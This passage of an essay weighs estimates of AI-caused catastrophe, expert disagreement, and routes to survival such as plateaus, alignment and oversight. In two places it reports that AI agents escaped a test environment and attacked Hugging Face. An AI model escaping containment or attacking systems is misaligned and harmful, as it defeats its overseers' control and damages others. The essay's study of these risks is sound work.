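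The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. In a scenario of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

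| Who | When they answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | about 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
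| Experts (panel), if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts (panel), if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

The two 10 percent figures in the last column are hardly comparable. A panel member could give 10 percent to the deaths of 830 million people and well under 1 percent to the deaths of everybody. An AI Impacts respondent could reach 10 percent by imagining a future in which machines run everything and nobody dies. IDM also describes a panel of 272 experts who rated most of the risks put to them as more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with a catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

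Wording affects the answers even within one survey. AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that nearly everyone who took part in 2023 answered questions that mentioned extinction, so the suspicion that only a worried handful did is wrong. However, nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not respond, and those who did may not be representative.

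A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the worries were mostly not existential, and Portfolio reports that 3 percent named existential risk first. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe and still worry mostly about deepfakes, much as Carlsmith once believed in the danger without feeling it.

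### Eight weeks of argument

People this far apart might agree more if they talked more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with two groups in April and May 2023. Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

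At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end they were at 0.12 and 20 percent. In percentage points the gap had closed by a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned group came down. In log odds it had closed by about 8 percent. Many participants said that it wasn't the arguments in the project that had moved them. (A peer-reviewed version came out in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

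The Institute found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried to understand, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. One reader of the study was less sure, because the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after the next few years. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change people's minds, but one of the best they found could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody,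 and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Over a thousand years, and with a wider set of disasters that included very low human well-being, the groups nearly agreed, with the concerned group at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30. So some of the sceptics doubted that disaster would come this century more than they doubted it would ever come. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to large animals when a cleverer species arrived. The sceptics also had less patience with theoretical arguments that take many steps.

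Another reader took the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates as strong evidence against the case for doom. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader argued, and if this one were an exception, it should have persuaded clever people with good predictive records to give at least 1 or 2 percent. The objection is fair, and it counts much more against Ruth's 99 percent than against an estimate of 20 percent. But the sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them more than theory, and there weren't many in 2023. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The same sceptics might well give a higher figure today.

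### Splitting the bill

Philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about what a person should do when an equally good judge disagrees with her. Most of their examples have nothing to do with AI, so the conclusions about Ruth and Omar go beyond anything they wrote. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends work out in their heads what each person owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been about equally reliable in the past, and neither is drunk or tired tonight. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely until they have checked, a response known as conciliation.

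Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 needs a reason to distrust the other friend that doesn't depend on the calculation they are arguing about. If she said that he must have made a mistake because she has done the sum, he could say the same to her.

Adam Elga turns this into a rule. Ruth should ask how likely she would have thought it, before looking into the question, that she rather than Omar would be right if they came to disagree like this. If the answer is 50 percent, she should now give herself a 50 percent chance of being right. Elga argues that ignoring the rule would let people treat their disagreements with others as evidence of their own good judgment. Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about a hundred questions and Ruth keeps her own answer every time. She could count a hundred cases in which she was right and Omar was wrong, and conclude that she is a much better judge, although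 nobody has checked any of the answers.

Christensen allows an exception. If the other friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, she can keep her answer of $43. Ruth may feel that she can dismiss 15 percent in the same way, but Omar may feel the same about 99 percent, and they have nothing like the bill's total to check either estimate against.

### The arithmetic of meeting halfway

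If Ruth and Omar treat each other as equals, the simplest approach is to average their credences, which gives 57 percent. This is correct if exactly one of them has read the evidence properly and each is equally likely to be the one who has.

They could instead take the geometric average of their odds by multiplying the odds together and taking the square root (or the cube root for three people, and so on). Ruth's odds of catastrophe are 99 to 1, or 99, and Omar's are 15 to 85, or about 0.176. The square root of 99 × 0.176 is about 4.2, so their average odds are about 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81 percent.

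| Credences in catastrophe | Ordinary average | Geometric average of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth 99%, Omar 15% | 57% | 81% |
| Ruth 99%, Omar 15%, a sceptic 1% | 38% | 36% |
| Ruth 99.99%, Omar 15% | 57% | 98% |
| The Institute's two groups at the end, 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |

In the second row the methods nearly agree, because Ruth's odds of 99 and the sceptic's odds of 1/99 cancel out, leaving only the cube root of Omar's odds. The methods diverge when one person's probability is close to 0 or 100% and nobody is equally extreme on the other side. Someone who averaged the forecasts of the Institute's two groups could get one in ten or about one in sixty, depending on the method.

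An advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether people pool their views before or after they hear some news. Suppose a technical advance halves everybody's odds of catastrophe. If Ruth and Omar average their odds geometrically, they get 68 percent whether they account for the advance before or after pooling. With ordinary averages, they get 53 percent if they account for it first and 40 percent if they pool first. But the geometric method lets someone who is nearly certain change the result a lot by adding nines. Ruth could raise the original pooled figure from 81 to 98 percent by saying 99.99 instead of 99, even though hardly anyone can feel the difference between those two levels of confidence.

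People usually recommend this exercise to Ruth, but Omar has to do it as well. If he counts her as an equal, he must raise his estimate from 15 percent to 57 or 81 percent. At 57 percent, his expected loss is 4.7 billion lives instead of 1.2 billion. If he counts the sceptic too, his estimate is still 36 or 38 percent, more than twice the original. It would fall, to 8 or 4 percent, only if he counted the sceptic and ignored Ruth, and nothing in conciliation justifies that choice.

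Averaging also hides what people disagree about. One of Hanania's readers suspects that some people who give low estimates are assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. A sceptic who assumes this could agree with Ruth about what an unrestrained race would lead to, and disagree with her only about whether governments will prevent one. They would learn more from discussing that question than from averaging 1 and 99.

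### Who counts as an equal

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts lack one even for predicting when AI will match humans in general ability, despite their knowledge of the systems. An AI researcher may understand how a model learns but know very little about pandemics or governments, both of which affect whether AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters have done well on questions that resolve within a few years, but extinction from AI is a longer-term and less familiar question.

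Elga limits when conciliation is required. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many connected questions, such as whether people have souls. Even if Ann sets aside her opinion on abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the other questions, so she has no reason to count Beth as an equal. A concerned forecaster like Ruth could similarly decide, from the sceptics' date of 2450, that they're poor judges of anything to do with AI. But then she would only have to listen to people who already agree with her about nearly everything, and somebody with enough strange opinions would never have to give up any of them.

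Average estimates can also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among people at a Harvard event, taken before it began. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2 percent in 2023, though to a slightly different question. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably not representative of Harvard as a whole. SMARTmania describes interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released with twelve current and former staff of the leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

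Selection also works in the other direction. People who think well of a technology are more likely to make a career of it, which could make AI researchers as a whole too optimistic. People at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because they now publish less at the venues it is drawn from. People who think the whole subject is nonsense rarely spend years writing papers to explain why.

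Self-selection into a field affects how many of its experts hold a view, but not how good their reasons are. Most volcanologists entered the field because they thought volcanoes were worth studying, and they are still the people to ask about volcanoes. Thomas Kelly, a critic of conciliation, imagined a tyrant who killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors would all agree, but their arguments would be no better or worse than before.

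Agreement is also weaker evidence when people get their opinions from the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their answers centred on 10 percent, the same as the median human answer in the latest survey. Such agreement would be impressive among 241 people who had each investigated the matter alone, but language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is mainly evidence about that text.

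Human experts are less extreme, but they read each other's work. Suppose that nine of Ruth's colleagues are also at 99 percent because they all found the same essay convincing. If she averages the ten of them with Omar, she gets 91 percent. If she counts the essay only once, she gets 57 percent again. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because the nine colleagues might have caught a mistake in the essay if they checked it carefully rather than merely admired it. In the Institute's study, one of the most informative things either group could have learned was whether their own peers would change their minds, which hints at how much people rely on their peers.

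### Keeping one's own estimate

Kelly's main objection to conciliation is that it leaves out the original evidence. Suppose that evidence supports a credence of 20 percent, but two people misread it so badly that one is at 70 and the other at 90. If they only had to meet halfway to be reasonable, 80 percent would become a reasonable credence as soon as they compared notes, even though it only averages two mistakes. Kelly thinks people should respond to all their evidence, including the fact that somebody capable reads the original evidence differently. Both people in a disagreement should then change their credences, but one who judged the original evidence well should generally change theirs less.

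Ruth can therefore stay fairly close to 99 if she has judged it well, and Omar can stay close to 15 if he has. This seems correct, and it's maddening, because each will be sure of being the one who judged well. With Christensen's restaurant rule, they at least know what to do. Kelly could answer that being easy to follow doesn't make a rule better, and that Ruth can always reexamine the arguments, as she should anyway.

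Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues more bluntly against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the habit of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever more qualified people disagree. His favourite example is the Bank of Japan. Some economists who blogged had persuaded him that the bank was creating too little money and costing the country enormous sums. It sounded absurd for a man with no training in economics to think he knew better than a central bank. In 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor, growth picked up, and Yudkowsky concluded that he had been right. He thinks this was possible because the officials had little to gain personally from setting good policy, and because he only had to choose between economists who already disagreed, which is much easier than outthinking all of them.

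One success doesn't show much, since people who confidently backed the wrong economists tend not to write about it. The point about incentives is better, but it can be used against anyone. Researchers at an AI company have an obvious reason to find the risk tolerable, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. A reader of the Institute's study saw a temptation on the other side too: people who expect catastrophe may find it hard to give up the thought that, if they are right, they may be among the most important people who ever lived.

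Steadfastness is also an option only for people who have their own reasons for their view. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with expert estimates that range from almost nothing to certainty. Someone who has never studied the arguments has no reading of her own to stand by, so the spread of expert opinion is most of her evidence. If she despairs because she saw one frightening interview with someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, she should lower her estimate considerably. Ruth has her own reading to stand by because she has worked on the problem for years.

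### Two ways to loosen despair

Disagreement could temper Ruth's despair by lowering her credence in catastrophe. Under the condition built on Fritz's threshold, despair wouldn't fit a credence of 57 percent, just as it wouldn't fit 50. It probably wouldn't fit 81 percent either, since odds of about four to one only justify saying "probably". A lot of fear would still fit.

Or Ruth's credence could stay high while she loses the right to treat the question as settled. Suppose a mathematician has checked her own proof and is 97 percent sure of it. A good colleague tells her he thinks there's a gap, though he can't yet say where. She suspects he is confused and lowers her confidence only to 95 percent. Still, she shouldn't tell people the theorem is proved until she and her colleague have gone through the proof together. Ruth might likewise stay at 95 percent, and be willing to bet on it, while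 accepting that the question is open as long as capable people dispute it. If that amounts to rationally suspending judgment, hope may fit and her despair may not.

Ruth may not be able to suspend judgment while her probability stays at 95 percent, because that doesn't sound like the middling confidence that suspending judgment requires. If "middling" means a range of probabilities, disagreement can make suspension rational only by lowering hers into that range. The lottery case gives some reason to think that suspending judgment doesn't depend on probability alone, but expert disagreement isn't much like a draw among identical tickets, and the mathematician's case is a better model for it.

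Either way, this argument weakens as Ruth's credence rises. If she has listened to everything Omar has to say and still puts catastrophe at 99 percent, she must think he is almost certainly wrong. It's hard to see why his view should then stop her from believing what she does. Similarly, Ben, who has had his rejection letter, needn't keep an open mind about the job just because an uncle tells him he's bound to have got it.

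The philosopher Carissa Véliz would probably say that Ruth and Omar are both deceiving themselves. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", so we can't learn much about the world from them. If so, neither 99 nor 15 percent is justified, and both of them should suspend judgment, which would allow Ruth to hope and Omar to worry. But Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which would be difficult for her to know if we were clueless.

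### Counting the same disagreement twice

Suppose Ruth's own reasons lead her to put the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. Omar puts it at 15, and after a long talk with him she settles on the average, 57. The next day a friend reminds her that experts disagree about this and suggests that she move a bit towards Omar. If she averages again she will be at 36 percent, and the day after that at about 26. If the friend keeps reminding her, she will end up close to 15, although Omar hasn't said anything new since their first conversation.

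The mistake is easy to see when it happens to Ruth in stages, but harder to see when somebody just announces a figure, because people rarely say whether they have already allowed for those who disagree. Ruth's arguments alone might have put her at 99.9 percent, and she might have come down to 99 out of respect for Omar. In that case, averaging her 99 with his 15 counts him twice. Nobody can tell from survey answers whether respondents made similar adjustments, so an average of a thousand answers may count a few famous people's opinions many times. It would help if people gave two numbers, one based on their own reasons and one that also takes other people's views into account.

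Ruth could also mistakenly count the disagreement twice, once in her credence and again in her feelings. If she has lowered her credence to 57 percent because experts disagree, their disagreement doesn't justify feeling calmer than 57 percent warrants, because that figure already reflects it. If she instead keeps her credence at 95 percent and suspends judgment, she should use 95 percent when deciding how hard to work or whether to warn anybody. She may revise her credence again if Omar offers an argument she hasn't heard.

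## Whether confident pessimists should distrust their own estimates

Suppose Omar moves abroad and Ruth never hears another opinion about AI. She still has the argument that led her to put the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, and she knows she has been wrong before. Do her past mistakes give her a reason to lower her estimate, even with nobody around to disagree?

### The chance that the argument is broken

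In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the earth, and physicists had written reports on its safety. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out a problem with such reports. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is only the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

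P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

To get the overall chance of catastrophe, we take the chance if the argument is sound and the chance if it isn't, weight each by how likely that case is, and add them. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

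Ord and colleagues focused on very low estimates, but they note that the situation is symmetric, so doubt about an argument also lowers very high ones. They weren't writing about AI, and the calculations about Ruth that follow aren't theirs.

Suppose Ruth's argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99 percent likely. She is 80 percent sure it is sound, and without it she would share Omar's estimate of 15 percent. Her overall credence should be 0.8 × 99 percent plus 0.2 × 15 percent, which is about 82 percent. Even an argument that made catastrophe certain couldn't take her above 91.5 percent if she thought it had a 10 percent chance of failing. To reach 99 percent even with such an argument, she would have to put the chance of failure below 1.2 percent, and to reach 99.99 percent, below one in 8,500.

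Published arguments fail more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum, because a paper can have a serious flaw that nobody notices. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. These researchers and engineers could check their data and equipment, whereas Ruth is reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

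Most slips in Ruth's argument, such as rounding errors, don't matter here, because only flaws that would reopen the question of humanity's survival count. If she says her 1 percent chance of survival already covers her own mistakes, she shouldn't lower her estimate of catastrophe again to allow for them. But then she is claiming to be almost 99 percent sure that a long argument about an unprecedented event has no serious flaw. She could check that confidence against how often her other long arguments have held up.

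Her answer affects whether her despair fits. At 82 percent, or at the 81 percent she could reach by pooling her odds with Omar's, despair probably wouldn't fit under the condition based on Fritz's threshold. Similarly, if there were a 20 percent chance that Ben's rejection letter was meant for someone else, he should call the office.

### What is left if the argument fails

Ruth can reply that 15 percent is the wrong figure to fall back on, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A man who misreads the timetable and concludes that he will miss his train may still miss it because of traffic. If Ruth has other reasons to expect catastrophe, losing her main argument might not change her estimate much. The table assumes that the argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99 percent likely.

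| Chance that the argument is sound | Falling back on 15% | Falling back on 50% | Falling back on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 89% | 97% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

People start with very different estimates of the risk. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel observes that some very worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. He thinks this question assumes a high starting credence that evidence has to lower, whereas he starts with a low one and needs arguments to raise it. One commenter replied that 50 percent might not be an unreasonable place to start once we suppose people will build something more powerful than themselves.

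But a 50 percent fallback still leaves Ruth at 89 percent. If her argument has a 20 percent chance of failing, she can stay at 99 percent only if the argument, when sound, makes catastrophe certain and she would put catastrophe at 95 percent or higher without it. The argument then adds at most four points to her estimate. Her case rests mainly on whatever supports the 95 percent, and that could have a flaw too.

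A better reply would be to find a second argument. Ord and colleagues note that an independent argument reduces the chance that every argument one relies on is mistaken. If Ruth had two, each 80 percent likely to be sound, there would be only a 4 percent chance that both were unsound, and her estimate could be about 96 percent. But the arguments would have to be independent. If both depend on the assumption that a superintelligence will have goals that conflict with ours, they will both be unsound if it doesn't.

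### Risks that never come into focus

Garfinkel's main point in that essay is that some risks stay frightening because people never get to see them clearly. When people first hear a plausible case that something might wipe out humanity, they might reasonably think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a major threat. If they could then see the matter clearly, there would be about a 90 percent chance that they would become less worried. Some risks do become clear. Garfinkel thinks a reasonable person who heard about overpopulation in the 1960s or 70s, for example, might have started at about 10 percent and come down later.

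He illustrates this with two slot machines. Each either always pays or never pays, and a gambler gives each a 10 percent chance of paying. The payouts are hidden, so she learns nothing by pulling the lever. The first machine has a model number, and if she calls the manufacturer, she will probably learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so her estimate for it stays at 10 percent. If the first machine does turn out never to pay, she is rationally more optimistic about the second than about the first, although she has learned nothing about the second.

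Garfinkel thinks AI may be like the unmarked machine. In 2022 he thought the case for danger relied on vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives", rough analogies, and the single example of human evolution. If so, researchers who worry more about AI than about climate change aren't irrational, but they will probably seem too worried to better-informed people later. A commenter thought 10 percent was far too high for a first reaction. If 99 percent of such scares shrink to a 1 percent risk and the rest turn out to be certain doom, the right starting figure is about 2 percent.

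The argument fits Omar's case quite well. His 15 percent might mean that he is 15 percent confident that AI is almost certainly deadly and 85 percent confident that it is hardly a threat, with no way to find out which. His fear would then be reasonable, and so would expecting better information to probably remove it.

Garfinkel's argument doesn't apply to Ruth in the same way, because it exempts people who think the existing arguments are nearly decisive and so believe they have already achieved clarity. But Ruth formed her view from much the same material that Garfinkel didn't find clarifying. Researchers have since seen real misbehaviour by AI agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. This makes the danger less speculative, but it still falls some way short of justifying near-certainty about superintelligence. Ruth can check how clear her view is by dividing her 99 percent estimate into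 parts and asking whether she believes each of them.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
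2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Confident pessimists see a serious obstacle to each way of avoiding catastrophe. AI progress has been fast, and heavy investment is funding more of it. A ban would need every country to agree, although each would gain from continuing to develop AI. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and will have reason to resist people who plan to control them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over time.

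Humanity survives if any of the four routes succeeds, so p(doom) is the chance that all four fail. To calculate it, multiply the chance that the first route fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through the fourth. The table gives each route's chance of *success* if the earlier ones have failed. The rows for Ruth and Omar assume that all four chances are equal, and the other rows come from the paper.

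| Who | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Omar | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 15% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

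To put the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, Ruth has to think that each of the four routes has about a 99.75 percent chance of failing, if she treats them as equally likely to fail. For Omar the figure is about 62 percent. Ruth can give the routes different chances, but if she gives any one of them more than a 1 percent chance of working, her probability of catastrophe falls below 99 percent, whatever she thinks of the others. The pessimist described by Cappelen and colleagues gives every route only a one in ten chance of working, which makes catastrophe much less likely than Ruth thinks it is.

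Ruth could say that the routes tend to fail together. In a world too competitive to agree on a ban, companies also rush the work on alignment, so once the ban has failed she may be right to expect little from the remaining routes. The method allows for this, because each chance after the first is conditional on the earlier routes having failed. But the argument doesn't justify a low chance for the technical plateau, because that route comes first.

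Cappelen and colleagues also consider a few thousand years, while Ruth considers one century. They answer some doubts about current AI methods by saying that such doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. Ruth can't use that answer, since the next few decades are a good part of her century. But they don't count loss of political control alone as doom, and if Ruth does, her total can be higher than theirs.

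(The paper also shows how easily a calculation can go wrong. It imagines a hesitant pessimist who gives each route between a 5 and a 25 percent chance, and puts the resulting p(doom) at roughly 24 to 81 percent. But 0.75⁴ is 32 percent, not 24.)

### Too many steps

Yudkowsky gives Ruth a good objection to this exercise. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* he warns against listing the stages that must happen before some outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things he thought Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage would have given Trump less than a 2 percent chance, but he won.

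Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says that people who have read about overconfidence are particularly likely to underestimate the chance of an outcome that depends on several steps, because they avoid giving any step a high probability. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That meant something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention if he did. Anyone who avoided figures as high as 90 percent would have put his overall chance too low.

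If Ruth refuses on principle to be more than 90 percent sure that any one of the four routes to survival will fail, her estimate of catastrophe can't exceed 66 percent, however strong her evidence is. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a fifth route to cover other survival stories, which would lower her maximum to 59 percent. With ten routes it would be 35 percent. Her estimate would then depend mostly on how many ways to survive somebody had listed.

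Dividing a question into many parts can also inflate an estimate, as the title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If Ruth lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a 20 percent chance, she gets an 89 percent chance that at least one happens. So a person can reach nearly any total by choosing whether to list ways to die or ways to survive, and how finely to divide them.

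*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method of dividing a big uncertain question into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Its author had used it to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, which means having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. He wanted to sign up and had decided beforehand how high the probability needed to be, but it came out too low. He thinks dividing the question makes people consider each step, which seems right, and the multiplication is valid. The mistake is usually in the later figures, because people forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened. For example, a candidate who has won enough delegates is stronger than he was at the start, so the estimate of his chances at the convention should be higher.

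So Ruth needn't give up 99 percent just because multiplying produces a lower number, but she has to say which of the lower figures is wrong. For instance, if she thinks a worldwide ban has less than one chance in a hundred, she should be able to explain what she knows about governments that makes her so sure.

### How past forecasts have turned out

If Ruth had made hundreds of predictions at 99 percent, she could see whether about one in a hundred had been wrong. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, takes many predictions to measure. Someone who says 99 percent when she should say 95 has a 36 percent chance of getting twenty such predictions all right, but a less than 1 percent chance of getting a hundred all right.

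The best evidence about people who forecast extinction comes from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

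| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. In 2026, after the tournament, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

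Across all 38 questions the two groups did about equally well. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change would also be correct about human extinction until it happened.

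The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views about disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants didn't give notably higher or lower estimates of extinction. Ruth and the superforecasters therefore can't use the superforecasters' mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad or their records in other contests to dismiss each other's estimates.

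The failures on AI count against some reasons for optimism. The median sceptic in the institute's later debate expected AI to overtake people as the main force in the world in 2450, and someone who keeps underestimating the speed of progress should be less sure of such a distant date. But the sceptics also doubted that a highly capable AI would kill everyone, and no mathematics test can settle that. Good short-range forecasting shows that a person pays attention to evidence and doesn't claim to know more than she does, but not that she understands what a superintelligence would want. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they won't reveal much about calibration at 99 percent, because most of the forecasts of extinction by that date were very low.

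### A history of confident predictions

A person's own record might be more telling than a group's. Yudkowsky is the best-known person near Ruth's end of the range. In June 2022, after the "Death With Dignity" post, Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time.

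Garfinkel gave several examples of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team could build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, to find a deep insight that would lead to an AI able to rewrite its own code. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought the arguments of the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the 50 percent chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time.

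Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller list would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded, in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a strong bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The nanotechnology forecast seemed especially relevant to him because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's forecast about AI.

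The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who work on new problems will have mixed records. He said that people without embarrassing predictions mostly haven't made any big ones, and that they didn't invent the arguments for AI risk. Ngo thinks that we should defer to others mainly about which ideas deserve attention, not about exact probabilities, and that Yudkowsky has done very well by that standard. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that exact probabilities can matter a lot. If doom from AI is 99.99 percent likely, preventing an extinction-level pandemic has a ten-thousandth of the value it would have without that risk, because people would survive to benefit in only one case in ten thousand. If doom is less than 50 percent likely, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

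Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky, but it gives little support to despair. Whether despair fits may depend on whether the right probability of catastrophe is 50 or 99 percent, and Ngo agrees with the critics that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident. He would adjust for this before relying on him.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's arguments, and Ruth isn't deferring to him. But she could check her own record, as Garfinkel checked Yudkowsky's, by looking up the dramatic predictions she was sure of at 20 and at 30, including those that don't embarrass her. If most of them came true, she has some reason to trust her judgment. If she had already predicted an apocalypse twice, she should raise her estimate of the chance that her present argument is flawed.

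### Low mood and high estimates

Ruth's misery may also be part of why her estimate is high. Han-Pile thinks despair distorts people's judgment of their chances, and psychologists have tested whether moods in general have a similar effect. They haven't tested this on p(doom), so applying it to Ruth is a guess.

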